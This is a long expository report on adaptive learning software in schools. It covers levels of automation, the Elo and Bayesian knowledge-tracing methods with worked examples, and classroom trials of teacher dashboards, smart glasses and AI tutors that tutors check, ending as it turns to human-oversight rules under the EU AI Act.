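Molenaar divides the software's work into three functions: detecting what a student does, diagnosing what the student knows, and acting by choosing a response. Suppose a student adds 1/2 and 1/3 and types 2/5. The software records the answer and how long the student took. It may recognise that the student added the top numbers and then the bottom numbers, and lower its estimate of the student's skill. Then it gives a hint or picks an easier problem.

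*Closing the loop* (Ninaus and Sailer, 2022) divides almost the same cycle into data recording, pattern detection and adaptivity. The pupil's answer to the next problem supplies new data, and the cycle starts again.

Detecting and diagnosing correspond to the first two of the four stages of automation, acquiring information and analysing it. Acting combines the other two, selecting an action and carrying it out, so it is easy to overlook the difference between software that recommends a problem to the teacher and software that sends it to the pupil.

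Most programs detect only what a student types or clicks, and when. Researchers have also recorded heart rate, eye movements and speech, and one method for diagnosing handwriting problems extracts up to 56 features, including the pressure and tilt of a digital pen. Molenaar considers acting the hardest function, because there are endless possible responses and little evidence about which works best in which circumstances. Even if a program identifies exactly which mistake the pupil made with 1/2 and 1/3, there may be no evidence on whether a hint, a worked example or an easier problem would help him most.

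The software can act in three places:

| Place | What the software adjusts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Feedback within a problem | It reminds the pupil to find a common denominator before adding |
| Task | The next problem | It picks another addition with smaller denominators |
| Curriculum | The order of topics, and when to return to one | It puts off subtraction, or brings addition back in two weeks |

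Most adaptive learning technology works at the task level. An intelligent tutoring system also follows and responds to each step of a student's solution. This only works in subjects where software can recognise a correct step, so the best-known systems teach maths and science. At the curriculum level, a vocabulary program called WRTS estimates how quickly each student forgets foreign words and uses this to decide when to repeat them.

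### Rating pupils and problems

To pick a suitable problem, the software needs to compare the student's ability with the problem's difficulty. Many programs do this with the Elo system, originally a way to rate chess players. Pelanek (2016), in *Applications of the Elo Rating System in Adaptive Educational Systems*, explains that each answer counts as a match between the student and the problem, which the student wins by answering correctly.

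The chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the two ratings:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Suppose that a new pupil and a new fractions problem both start at 0. The chance of a correct answer is then 0.5. The pupil gets it right, which counts as 1, and the software moves the ability rating by a fraction of the difference between the result and the expectation. With a step size of 0.4, this gives:

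new ability = 0 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2

The problem's difficulty falls by the same amount, to −0.2. The ratings move further when the result is more surprising. If the pupil next solved a problem of difficulty 2, which he had only a 14% chance of doing, his ability would rise by 0.34. Solving a problem of difficulty −2, which he had a 90% chance of doing, would raise it by only 0.04.

The software can use these ratings to choose problems once somebody sets a target success rate. *Young Learners' Regulation of Practice Behavior in Adaptive Learning Technologies* describes a program, widely used in Dutch schools, that picks problems the pupil has a 75% chance of answering correctly. In the formula above, a 75% chance requires a difficulty about 1.1 below the pupil's ability, so a pupil at 0.2 would get a problem at about −0.9. With a target of 90%, the same pupil would get one at about −2.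 He would succeed more often and be challenged less, though the software's estimate of his ability would be the same.

Designers make other choices that the teacher may never see. A large step size gives the last few answers too much weight, while a small one makes the software slow to register a pupil's improvement. Many systems therefore start with large steps and shorten them as they collect answers. Math Garden, an online practice program, also scores speed. In a simple version of its rule with a 20-second limit, a correct answer after 5 seconds earns 15 points and a wrong one loses 15, but after 18 seconds the gain or loss is only 2 points. A pupil who works slowly and carefully would earn less than an equally accurate pupil who works fast.

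### When has a pupil learned enough?

Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, another common method, estimates the probability that a student knows a particular skill. An early version, described in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, kept a separate estimate for each of several hundred programming rules. A tutorial called *KT Learning Lab 1* explains the four numbers that the method needs for each skill. For adding fractions, they might be:

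| Number | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | The pupil already knows the skill | .40 |
| Slip | A pupil who knows it answers wrongly | .10 |
| Guess | A pupil who doesn't know it answers correctly | .20 |
| Learning rate | A pupil who doesn't know it learns it while doing the problem | .10 |

Among 100 pupils like this one, 40 would know the skill and 60 would not. Of the 40 who know it, 36 would answer correctly and 4 would slip. Of the 60 who don't, 12 would guess correctly. Pupils who know the skill would therefore give 36 of the 48 correct answers, so a correct answer raises the estimate from .40 to 36/48, or .75. The pupil may also have learned the skill from the problem, which adds a tenth of the remaining .25 and brings the estimate to .775.

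A second correct answer raises the estimate to about .945 and a third to .989. The software moves the pupil on when the estimate reaches a mastery threshold, often .95. This pupil would therefore move on after three correct answers, or after two if the threshold were .90.

If the pupil gets the second problem wrong, the estimate drops from .775 to .37. But if the designer had set the probability of a slip at .30, as the tutorial does in its example, the first correct answer would have raised the estimate to .73, and the same mistake would have lowered it only to about .55. The usual version of the method also treats a request for help as a wrong answer, so a cautious pupil who asks for a hint may have to practise longer than one who guesses.

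*How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?* (Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues, 2025) tested mastery thresholds with data from Rori, a maths tutor that pupils use through WhatsApp. Pupils who finished a lesson with a mastery estimate of at least .98 answered 83% of the next lesson's problems correctly, compared with 69% for those between .95 and .98. After the researchers allowed for differences between pupils and between problems, the gap was about four percentage points. They concluded that a threshold above .95 can bring further benefits. But nobody had assigned pupils to different thresholds, so the data can't show that extra practice caused the better results. Extra practice also takes time, and the paper cites earlier research in which up to 58% of practice was unnecessary when the system was badly tuned.

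Rori let pupils choose their topic and school year and change either at any time, and it did not use a threshold to hold them back. The same estimate could therefore determine what a pupil does next, appear in a report to the teacher or have no effect on the lesson. A program's level of automation depends on what it does with the estimate, so a more accurate estimate doesn't by itself raise the level.

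### Molenaar's six levels

Molenaar adapted the six levels of SAE J3016 to the classroom. For each level, she described who controls the learning environment, who monitors the technology and when it alerts the teacher.

| Level | Who controls | Who monitors | When the software alerts the teacher | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Full teacher control | Teacher | Teacher | Does not apply | A classroom where technology organises nothing |
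| 1. Teacher assistance | Teacher | Teacher | It supplies information but has no control to hand back | Teacher dashboards |
| 2. Partial automation | Teacher, except for specific tasks | Teacher, all the time | Teachers follow its work, often on a dashboard | Snappet, which picks problems and gives feedback |
| 3. Conditional automation | Software, for a wider set of tasks | Teacher | At critical moments, such as when a pupil progresses too slowly | Cognitive Tutor, which picks problems and responds to each step |
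| 4. High automation | Software, within one subject | Usually nobody | Only in exceptional cases | MathSpring, which offers teaching, practice and feedback and helps students choose goals |
| 5. Full automation | Software, in every subject and situation | Nobody | Never | Alelo, a language program that might develop in this direction |

A teacher dashboard shows what students are doing and how the software judges their progress. At level 1, a teacher might see there that eight students got the last fractions problem wrong and decide to explain common denominators again. At level 2, the software would already have given those eight an easier problem, leaving the teacher free to explain the idea to whoever needs it.

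When the chapter came out, level 1 was the standard in OECD countries, and most of the technology that schools used widely was at level 1 or 2. Snappet was in 2,800 Dutch primary schools, 45% of the total. Cognitive Tutor, an American program now called MATHia, had about 600,000 students.

Molenaar doubted that level 5 was the right goal for schools. For decades, the usual ambition for AI in education had been for each student to learn one-on-one from a computer. The best-known argument for this came from Benjamin Bloom, who reported in 1984 that individual tutoring improved results by two standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the average tutored student would then do better than about 98% of students in an ordinary class. A later analysis by Kurt VanLehn found that human tutors had a smaller benefit of about 0.75 standard deviations, which would put the average tutored student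 ahead of about 77% of untutored students, and that good tutoring software could match it.

That is still a large benefit, but it applies to well-defined subjects. Molenaar pointed out that schools have goals beyond subject knowledge and that teachers are responsible for their students' well-being. She preferred hybrid systems, in which people and AI each contribute what they do best. She also thought that moving gradually through the levels would help teachers trust AI. Like the American armed services before her, she used levels as a roadmap, but she did not assume that schools should reach the highest one.

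She wrote that, to her knowledge, nobody had yet applied levels of automation to education, but Donald Clark, a writer on learning technology, had proposed five levels on his blog in 2016, also modelled on those for cars. He called them Tech, Assistive, Analytic, Hybrid and Autonomous. He put adaptive learning systems that work alongside a teacher at level 4, and thought Duolingo, a language app, was attempting level 5.

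Clark's levels mostly rank kinds of technology. Data compression is at level 1, and software that helps a college reduce its dropout rate is at level 3. An app that scans a maths problem with a phone camera and gives the full solution is only at level 2, although a pupil who uses it for homework has handed the whole problem to the app. Molenaar's levels are more useful for describing who makes the decisions.

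### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Molenaar kept the names of most of the SAE levels but moved some of the boundaries. At level 1 of J3016, the car steers or controls its speed, whereas a dashboard at Molenaar's level 1 only informs the teacher. A car that only informed its driver would be at level 0. Drivers may look away at level 3 of J3016, but teachers have to monitor the technology until Molenaar's level 4.

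Her level 2 also covers a wide range of software, which according to the OECD chapter may describe, diagnose, advise and in specific cases act. A program that suggests a fractions problem and waits for the teacher could therefore be at the same level as one that sends the problem without asking. On the 1978 scale, the first would be at level 4 and the second at level 7.

Alelo is an odd example of where level 5 might begin, because it teaches only languages. By Molenaar's definition, software that runs everything within one subject is at level 4, just as a taxi that drives itself only in certain cities is. To reach level 5, Alelo would have to teach other subjects, however well it taught languages.

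A car has one driver, who must take over within seconds when the car can't continue. A teacher may have thirty pupils working at different points, and the software can alert her to several at once. If each pupil got stuck once in a 45-minute lesson and needed three minutes of help, the teacher would need 90 minutes, so half the pupils would get no help.

A stuck pupil, however, is in no immediate danger. According to Snappet's guide for teachers (2020), a pupil who is stuck can ask for help or work on another suitable topic until the teacher is available. This resembles a level 4 car that pulls over safely when it can't go on, although Molenaar puts Snappet at level 2. More serious failures in the classroom tend to be slow, such as weeks of work that is too easy, and may never trigger an alert.

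The scale also has no separate measure of the student's control. TUM's *Six Grades of Automation*, a summary from the Technical University of Munich, describes it as a transition from full teacher control to complete technology control. But *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* distinguishes instructor, student, system and shared control. MathSpring is at level 4 because the teacher has no part in its decisions. It helps students choose their own goals, but a program that chose every goal for them could also be at level 4.

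Students can even feel more in control when their teacher has less control. *AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome* (2025) reports a randomised trial that compared an AI agent, a human teacher and an online course. On average, students taught by the agent rated their own control 0.73 points higher than those with a human teacher, and 0.42 points higher than those on the course. Feeling in control is different from making the decisions, and a scale that runs from teacher to technology can't show how much students do of either.

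The six levels also leave out other people who control what students work on. *Should There be a Teacher In-the-Loop?* (2026), a study of maths tasks that AI adapts to the interests of middle school students, notes that teachers, students and curriculum developers have traditionally divided control over such tasks. A teacher at level 0 who works straight through a textbook has full control in Molenaar's sense, but the textbook's author chose every problem.

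### One product, several decisions

Molenaar classes a program that adjusts only steps, tasks or the curriculum as partial automation, and says one that combines them moves towards conditional automation. She describes Snappet as doing all three, since it marks answers, picks problems and uses predictions to determine when a pupil should start a new topic. Yet she classifies these actions as partial automation, and Snappet's dashboards as teacher assistance.

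The lower level may be justified, because Snappet gives direct feedback on answers, while Cognitive Tutor follows the steps within a problem. The teacher also keeps more control than the list suggests. According to Snappet's guide, she is in charge of the lesson plan and can add topics to a pupil's personal set with one click. A document published by EdReports, which reviews American teaching materials, confirms that teachers can assign a pupil to any topic in Snappet's maths curriculum.

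The four stages of automation give a clearer picture if each decision has its own column:

| Stage | Which problem comes next? | Which topics should the pupil practise? | Who needs extra teaching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Software records and marks the answers | Software records progress on each topic | Software records the answers; the teacher also watches and listens |
| Analysing it | Software estimates the pupil's level | Software compares progress with a target; the teacher interprets it | Software shows who is stuck; the teacher works out why |
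| Selecting an action | Software picks the problem | Teacher chooses the topics | Teacher decides whom to help and how |
| Carrying it out | Software displays the problem | Software provides the practice | Teacher explains |

The profile for the next problem is high at all four stages. The profile for the topics is roughly high, medium, low, high, and the profile for extra teaching is medium, medium, low, low. "Partial automation" is a reasonable label for the whole product, but a teacher could not guess any of the three profiles from it. For example, she could not work out from the label whether she could stop a particular problem from reaching a pupil.

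Even this table leaves out decisions about goals, which the four stages presuppose. Snappet, for example, automatically sets every pupil a target for each topic, based on all the pupil's previous work. A pupil who did badly last year because he was ill might get a lower target this year, then reach it and appear to be doing well. The teacher would have to know how the software sets targets to realise that the pupil could do more.

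A product's level can also change within a lesson. In the Dutch program that aims for a 75% chance of success, all pupils first do the same problems, and then the software chooses each pupil's next problem. This choice becomes fully automated mid-lesson without the teacher changing any setting.

### Help in both directions

Holstein, Aleven and Rummel's *A Conceptual Framework for Human–AI Hybrid Adaptivity in Education* (2020) describes how people and AI can extend each other's abilities, whereas a ranking of control treats any control the software gains as control the teacher loses. The framework distinguishes goals, perception, action and decisions, and in each of these people can help the AI or the AI can help people.

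| What they extend | The software helps the teacher | The teacher helps the software |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | It prompts her to reconsider a goal that conflicts with good teaching practice | She tells it that the class must finish fractions by June |
| Perception | It directs her attention to a pupil whom it can't help well | She tells it that a pupil has difficulties at home |
| Action | It finds a suitable example while she is helping a pupil | She writes hints for it to give |
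| Decisions | It suggests how to help a group | She replaces a problem that it has picked |

Some of these exist. Lumilo, a pair of smart glasses for teachers, points out pupils who may need a person's help, and teachers regularly override the choices of tutoring software. Others are proposals, especially those in which the software learns something from the teacher. Holstein and colleagues found that researchers had paid much less attention to how teachers could help software notice more than to how software could help teachers do so.

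Holstein and colleagues' discussion of goals explains a conflict that Molenaar's levels don't capture. Software with a mastery threshold keeps a pupil on adding fractions until the pupil's estimated mastery is high enough, but the teacher may be under pressure to keep the whole class on schedule. Teachers often move slower pupils on by hand, sometimes knowing that this may harm the pupils' learning. On Molenaar's scale, such a teacher has only kept some control. Holstein and colleagues ask whether the software is designed for the same goal as the teacher's, and suggest that software that took the schedule into account could help her decide which pupils to move on with the least harm.

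They also separate help that works only while the software is running from help that lasts. If the glasses point out a struggling pupil, the teacher can help him today. If they also teach her to recognise the signs, she can help the next one without the glasses. Two products at the same level could differ completely in this respect, which matters to anyone worried about teachers losing skills.

The framework's categories have no order, however, and Holstein and colleagues expect almost every real system to combine several of them. A head teacher therefore can't use the framework to set a simple limit, such as no software above level 2 for children under eight. It is more useful to a designer who has already decided that teacher and software will work together and wants to know what each could offer.

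### AI tutors in 2025 and 2026

Many newer tools use large language models, which can write problems or answer questions in ordinary language. *SnapClass* (2025) describes a system for programming lessons in which pupils ask a chatbot for help while they work. The teacher can read each pupil's chat and a summary of it, and a dashboard shows who has raised a hand and how far each pupil's program has progressed. The system can also draft a marking guide, which the teacher edits before using. Its developers have yet to carry out studies with more teachers and pupils, so its place on the scale is based on its design rather than its results.

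When teachers use a language model to personalise maths problems, they can change the level of automation with each request. A teacher might ask for a fractions problem about the steel band one of her pupils plays in, or for one about something that twelve-year-olds like, which leaves the model to choose the interest as well. *Should There be a Teacher In-the-Loop?* suggests that letting the model choose may work better when the teacher knows little about the interest, but worse when the pupils don't resemble the typical child in the model's answers.

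Rori's level depends on where a pupil uses it. It explains topics, sets ten problems at a time, marks them and gives hints on request. More than 63,000 people in seven African countries have used it, some alone and some alongside school lessons. When a child uses it on a phone at home, no teacher controls or monitors the work, which fits level 4. In a classroom, the teacher can decide when pupils use it and watch them work.

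The table gives the nearest level for each tool, judged by who controls and monitors its work:

| Tool | What the AI does | What people decide | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot in *SnapClass* | Answers questions about a program | The pupil decides when to ask; the teacher sets the work and can read the chats | 2 |
| Marking guides in *SnapClass* | Drafts the guide | The teacher writes the request and edits the draft | 2 |
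| Personalised maths problems | Writes the problem, and sometimes chooses the interest | The teacher decides how much to leave to the AI | 2 |
| Rori in a classroom | Explains, sets and marks problems, gives hints | The pupil chooses the topic; the teacher decides when to use it | 2 or 3 |
| Rori at home | The same | The pupil chooses the topic | 4 |
| The AI agent in the randomised trial | Teaches in place of a human teacher | Students decide how to interact with it | 4, for that lesson |

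Half the rows are at level 2, even though a teacher has much less control over a chatbot that answers a pupil immediately than over a draft that waits for her corrections.

Snappet itself is still at level 2. Snappet's *Always the Best Exercises at Every Moment* reports, without giving figures, that its software has become much better at picking the next problem, so that pupils progress more with fewer exercises. Even a large improvement would not change the level, because the software already picked the problems. Snappet's *Your best for the classroom* lists a newer feature in which AI only suggests classroom activities, and the teacher still runs them.

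Other parts of Molenaar's 2021 account are out of date. She wrote that few tutoring systems existed for subjects without clear-cut answers, and that highly autonomous ones covered only a limited part of the curriculum. A general-purpose chatbot can now discuss a history essay as readily as a fractions problem. She also suggested that Alelo's ability to analyse a student's language might be a first step towards full automation. Conversation has since become an ordinary feature, and Rori offers it over a slow mobile connection.

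Covering many subjects does not put chatbots at level 5. Molenaar's scale rests on the assumption that software organises more of a pupil's learning as it covers more subjects. A chatbot may cover every subject and organise nothing, because it responds only when the pupil asks. It might explain common denominators very well to a pupil who should already have moved on to percentages. Software that picked every problem in a single maths course would cover far less but make more of the decisions about how learning is organised.

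The levels also assume that teachers know what they have handed over. At level 2, as Molenaar describes it, teachers give the technology control over specific tasks. Ma et al. (2026), in *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions*, apply her model to generative AI and warn that control may shift away from instructors when students learn through chats they can't easily see or interpret. If a pupil gets help with fractions from a chatbot on his own phone, his teacher has not given it control of anything. She may still choose every problem herself, as at level 0, while the chatbot does the part of the work he was supposed to learn from.

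## What happens when teachers share control with software?

Researchers have tested several ways for teachers and software to share control, in studies with real pupils. In some, the software only informs the teacher. In others, it picks the work while she monitors, suggests replies for her to choose from, or drafts messages that she has to approve. Pupils have usually learned at least as much under these arrangements as without them, but the gains are mostly small and depend on how much attention the teacher can spare.

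### Glasses that show who is stuck

When a class works with tutoring software, pupils may be at different points in the course, and the teacher can't tell from across the room who needs her help. In *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education*, Holstein and Aleven (2021) describe how they built Lumilo, the smart glasses for teachers, to help with this. Through the glasses, a teacher sees an icon above each pupil's head. A red question mark, for example, means the pupil is unlikely to master a skill without more help than the software can give. The teacher can then select the pupil to see which skills are causing trouble, with examples of recent mistakes.

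Teachers helped design the glasses. They wanted to keep their eyes on the class, because they learn a lot from pupils' faces and posture. They also valued seeing pupils' mistakes next to the software's diagnosis, and often used the mistakes to second-guess the diagnosis.

With Bruce McLaren, Holstein and Aleven tested Lumilo in an experiment published in 2018. It involved 343 middle school students in 18 classes, taught by eight teachers. The students took a test on linear equations, practised for two lessons with a tutoring system called Lynnette, and took another test. The researchers randomly assigned each class to one of three conditions:

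| Condition | What the teacher could see |
|---|---|
| No glasses | Whatever she noticed as she walked around |
| Simple glasses | Any student's screen, from a distance |
| Full Lumilo | The same, plus the icons and diagnoses |

Students learned more with the full version than in either other condition. Part of the benefit came from the icons and diagnoses, and part from the glasses themselves. According to The Hechinger Report's *The psychological impact of student surveillance on learning*, students worked harder and tried less often to trick the software when they saw their teacher wearing the glasses, whether or not she was using them. Without the simple glasses as a comparison, the researchers would have attributed this effect to the diagnoses too.

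The full version also led teachers to spend much more time with students who had done badly on the first test, and those students improved more than similar students in the other two conditions. Students who had started with high scores did neither better nor worse. In the other conditions, students who started ahead tended to benefit more from the software.

Teachers using Lumilo spent about 24 seconds with a student at a time, often just to ask why the student had taken a certain step or to offer encouragement. At that rate, a teacher could visit each of thirty students once in about 12 minutes.

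In one of the trial lessons, Lumilo reported that a seventh-grader might be off task. The teacher knew that this was unusual for the student and asked how the day was going. The student had been through a break-up at the weekend, and the teacher offered a day off from maths. The software had detected the behaviour correctly but had no information about the cause, which the teacher learned by asking.

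The experiment covered only one topic and two lessons. All the teachers had taught maths for at least five years and had used tutoring software before. The results are good evidence that information can help an experienced teacher, but they don't show whether the effect would last once the glasses were no longer new.

### What teachers do with a dashboard

Most teachers who get information from software get it from an ordinary screen. For *How Teachers integrate Dashboards into their Feedback Practices* (2020), Knoop-van Campen and Molenaar sent observers to 65 lessons in Dutch primary schools that used Snappet, the program that picks each pupil's next problem. The observers recorded 3,410 instances of feedback, about one a minute. Of those with an identifiable source, 56% came from the teacher's own initiative, 26% from a pupil's question and 18% from the dashboard.

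The dashboard therefore prompted about nine pieces of feedback per lesson. For each one, the teacher has to notice the information, know what she wants to find out from it, interpret it and choose a response. In one of Knoop-van Campen and Molenaar's examples, the dashboard shows only that a pupil called Lia makes many mistakes. Her teacher concludes that Lia can't simplify mixed fractions and needs to learn to take out the whole numbers first.

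When teachers used the dashboard in only one part of the lesson, their feedback after checking it was mostly about behaviour. Teachers who went back to it throughout the lesson more often gave feedback about the task, which Knoop-van Campen and Molenaar consider more helpful. But the study didn't measure what pupils learned, and the difference may exist because teachers who already give good feedback find it easier to consult a screen while teaching.

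Dashboards can also change who gets help, though not always as Lumilo did. An earlier study, *Teacher dashboards in practice* (Molenaar and Knoop-van Campen, 2017), found that teachers acting on their own initiative mostly helped pupils of low ability. After looking at the dashboard, they more often helped pupils of middle and high ability.

The difference may come from what each display shows. Snappet is designed for every pupil to get about 75% of the adaptive problems right, so strong and weak pupils should have a similar number of red circles on the dashboard. A teacher who relies on the red circles will therefore see strong pupils who seem to need help. Lumilo warned teachers about students who were unlikely to master a skill. The teachers also had different habits to begin with, since the Dutch teachers already gave most of their attention to weaker pupils. Designers therefore can't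 assume that giving teachers more information will lead them to help the pupils who need it most.

Teachers also vary greatly in how they use dashboards. Van Leeuwen, Knoop-Van Campen and colleagues, in *How teacher characteristics relate to how teachers use dashboards*, suggest that teachers' own characteristics could explain this variation. The same product at the same level of automation may therefore have a large effect in one classroom and none in another.

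### Software that picks the work

Snappet informs the teacher, and it also marks answers and picks problems while she monitors. Faber's *Effects of digital formative assessment tools on teaching quality and student achievement* describes a randomised trial of the program. The trial, which Faber published with Hans Luyten and Adrie Visscher in 2017, measured the maths results of 1,808 third-grade pupils and the spelling results of 1,605.

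Pupils who used Snappet made more progress in maths than those in the control group, and their motivation improved, but their spelling did not. They had done fewer spelling problems than maths problems in Snappet, and the software had adapted a smaller share of the spelling problems. The best 20% of pupils gained the most in maths, although the others also gained more than similar pupils in the control group.

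It is hard to say which part of Snappet produced the gain, because the schools got automatic marking, adaptive problems and a dashboard together. Pupils may also have learned more because they did more problems, but Faber couldn't check this because nobody had counted how many the control group did. Classroom observations suggested that the teacher's use of the information mattered. But the trial had no group in which the software picked problems and the teacher had no dashboard, so it can't show how much the teacher's monitoring added.

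Later results are mixed. *Digital, adaptive software* (Bruijn, 2020), a master's thesis, compared the standardised test results of two groups of sixth-graders from 2016 to 2019 and found that using Snappet did not significantly predict maths performance. The thesis is weaker evidence than the randomised trial because Bruijn had little information about how much the schools used the program. Still, it suggests that buying the software isn't enough to produce a visible gain.

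Giving teachers such information has a small benefit on average. *A best-evidence meta-analysis of the effects of digital monitoring tools for teachers* (Faber, Feskens and Visscher, 2022) combined 14 studies of tools that help teachers follow their students' progress. The average effect on achievement was 0.12 standard deviations, and 0.10 in maths. If results follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.12 would move an average student ahead of about 55% of the class. That could still be worthwhile if the tool is cheap and saves the teacher time.

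In her dissertation, Faber concluded that the more effective tools gave teachers frequent, detailed feedback that was easy to interpret. She had also studied a tool for analysing standardised tests, which pupils took only twice a year. Among the teachers who used it, those who adapted their lessons more to different pupils did not get better results. A teacher may learn from such a test that her class is adding the denominators only after she has finished teaching fractions.

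### Suggestions at the press of a button

Tutor CoPilot, a tool for human tutors who teach maths by online chat, leaves each decision to the tutor. When a pupil makes a mistake, the tutor can press a button to get three suggested replies. She can use one, edit it, ask for new ones or pick from seven other teaching strategies. This is close to level 3 of the 2000 list, where the computer narrows the selection to a few, except that she can also ignore the suggestions and write her own reply.

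Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested Tutor CoPilot for about seven weeks with 783 tutors and 1,013 students from a school district in the southern United States. They randomly chose which tutors got the tool. At the end of a lesson, students took a short test that they had to pass to move on. When the tutor had access to Tutor CoPilot, 66% passed, compared with 62% when the tutor did not.

Less skilled tutors benefited most:

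| Tutors | Students who passed without the tool | Students who passed with it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 66% |
| Less experienced | 61% | 68% |
| Lower-rated | 56% | 65% |

Students of lower-rated tutors with the tool did at least as well as students of higher-rated tutors without it. Tutors with it more often asked students to explain their thinking and less often gave generic praise, such as "good try". The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year, far less than ordinary coaching.

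The tutors didn't use the tool in most sessions. Wang and colleagues estimate that having access to it raised the pass rate by 4 percentage points, while using it raised the rate by 14. If access helped only through use, tutors used the tool in roughly 4/14, or 29%, of sessions. Some tutors complained that its suggestions were "too smart" for the pupils and that they had to simplify them.

The trial found no significant improvement in maths scores at the end of the year. An improvement would have been hard to detect because students kept changing tutors, and the same student might have a tutor with the tool one day and one without it the next. The trial also didn't test what happens when the tool is taken away, which Wang and colleagues leave for future research. Tutors who have read hundreds of good questions may have learned to ask them unaided, or they may have come to depend on the tool.

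### Approving every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British trial that Google ran with Eedi, an online maths platform. LearnLM, a language model that Google had trained for teaching, drafted messages to pupils, and a tutor had to approve each one before it was sent, which is level 5 on the 1978 scale. Tutors could send a draft as it was, edit it or replace it, and were supposed to send only what they would have been happy to write themselves.

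The trial took place in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five secondary schools. When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform gave help and then asked the question again. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to get written hints and 74 to get tutoring by chat. They then randomly assigned each tutoring session to a human tutor alone or to LearnLM with a tutor checking it. The table gives the estimated share of pupils who succeeded, adjusted for their earlier performance.

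| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, checked by a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of tutoring clearly helped pupils correct their mistakes better than hints did. The difference between them is less certain. In the next unit, pupils did 5.5 percentage points better after sessions with LearnLM, but the 95% interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better on this measure, so an advantage is likely, but it is safer to conclude only that LearnLM was at least as good.

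Tutors sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4% including those where they changed only one or two characters, such as by deleting an emoji. The most common reason for edits was pacing, at 44%. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a pupil had understood and wanted to move on. Another 34% of edits made a message clearer or more accurate, and about 20% changed its tone.

The researchers report only five factual errors in all the drafts, or 0.1%, and no harmful content. In one of the errors, LearnLM misread which answer a pupil had chosen. However, the tutors' review after the trial covered the drafts they had edited or rewritten, so it would have missed any wrong message that a tutor had approved without noticing. A high approval rate may mean that the drafts were good or that the tutors had stopped reading carefully, and the pupils' good results only partly show which is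 true.

The trial also had no sessions in which LearnLM worked unchecked, so it shows that the combination of LearnLM and checking worked, but not how much the checking added. Comparing checked and unchecked messages would show this, though a school might reasonably want more evidence of safety before taking part.

Checking took time. In a small simulation after the trial, an average session took a tutor 5.1 minutes with LearnLM and 3.9 minutes without it. But tutors could handle more conversations at once, 3.5 instead of 2.3, so the number of sessions per hour rose from about 35 to 41:

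60 / 3.9 × 2.3 ≈ 35

60 / 5.1 × 3.5 ≈ 41

The cost per session fell by about 14%, a useful saving for a tutoring company but far from enough for a class teacher. If thirty pupils were chatting at once, a school would need nine tutors to check the messages.

### Simple software and busy teachers

In his 2016 paper *Stupid Tutoring Systems, Intelligent Humans*, the education researcher Ryan Baker argued for leaving more decisions to people. He observed that the tutoring systems in wide use were much simpler than the ones researchers had imagined. People are slow to search large amounts of data, but once they know what is happening, they can respond flexibly and notice when a response isn't working. Baker therefore suggested using data to inform teachers instead of trying to build ever more intelligent tutors.

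Lumilo supports this argument, since its icons led to conversations that no tutoring system would have had. Language models weaken part of the argument, because software can now respond much more flexibly than in 2016. But LearnLM's trouble with pacing suggests that an informed person still has a role.

The main practical objection is that teachers don't have time to be informed. Kennisnet's Dutch report *Krassen op het dashboard* ("Scratches on the dashboard") draws on interviews with twelve teachers and technology staff who used Snappet or Gynzy, a similar program. Almost all the teachers were pleased that they no longer had to mark exercise books, but they spent part of the time saved interpreting the dashboards. They sometimes had to open five to eight screens to understand how a pupil was doing on one learning goal.

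For a class of 25, that would be 125 to 200 screens for a single goal. Viewing them at ten seconds each would take 21 to 33 minutes. If the software first picked out the five pupils who most needed attention, the teacher could view all their screens in four to seven minutes. Baker's proposal therefore works only if the software does some of the analysis, so the teacher has to trust it not to miss anyone.

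The software can also create work. Snappet needed 400 to 600 answers at the start of the year to estimate a pupil's level, and then about 30 for each new goal. One teacher told Kennisnet that when she taught a lesson without computers, her pupils had to catch up on the Snappet version with another teacher so the system had its data, which she called double work. A study of how much time the software saves on marking might not include this extra work.

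There is some evidence that teachers rely on the software too much. Kennisnet quotes a school leader who complained that teachers accepted whatever the program produced without question. Laboratory studies have found the same tendency even in people who had been warned that an aid could be wrong. More explanation does not always help. Holstein and Aleven cite an experiment in which people who could see more of how a model worked became worse at catching its errors, apparently because they had too much to take in.

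Some teachers also felt sidelined by the software. One taught her pupils certain strategies and wanted them to think about how to approach each problem, but Snappet gave them a ready-made calculation method that wasn't always the one she had in mind. She then walked around the room reminding everybody to use scrap paper. At one time, Snappet also listed its own lessons at the top of the screen, so teachers who wanted to use another publisher's had to scroll down. No level of automation covers this kind of influence, because teachers still made the choice themselves.

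Others felt the opposite. One teacher said the program made the teacher important again, because she could see during the lesson what her pupils needed instead of finding out when she marked their work that evening. Kennisnet was looking for problems and doesn't claim that its interviewees were typical, so the interviews can't show how common either feeling is. In the British trial, three of the five tutors interviewed said they had learned new ways of teaching from LearnLM, and one admitted she was disappointed whenever she had to work without its suggestions. She may have become a better tutor, more dependent on the software, or both.

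### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists four such uses in education:

- deciding who gets into a school or course, or which one they are assigned to
- evaluating what students have learned, including when the result steers their learning
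- assessing what level of education a person should receive or can have access to
- watching for cheating in tests

Software that estimates a pupil's skill and uses the estimate to choose problems appears to fit the Act's wording about steering learning. A dashboard that only rates pupils' progress may count too, because it evaluates what they have learned. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people, for example by using personal data to judge their performance. The rules can therefore still apply to software with a low level of automation. They might not apply to a tool like Tutor CoPilot, which suggests wording to a tutor, because it doesn't grade anybody.

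Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The table shows how the article's main requirements apply to software that picks fractions problems.

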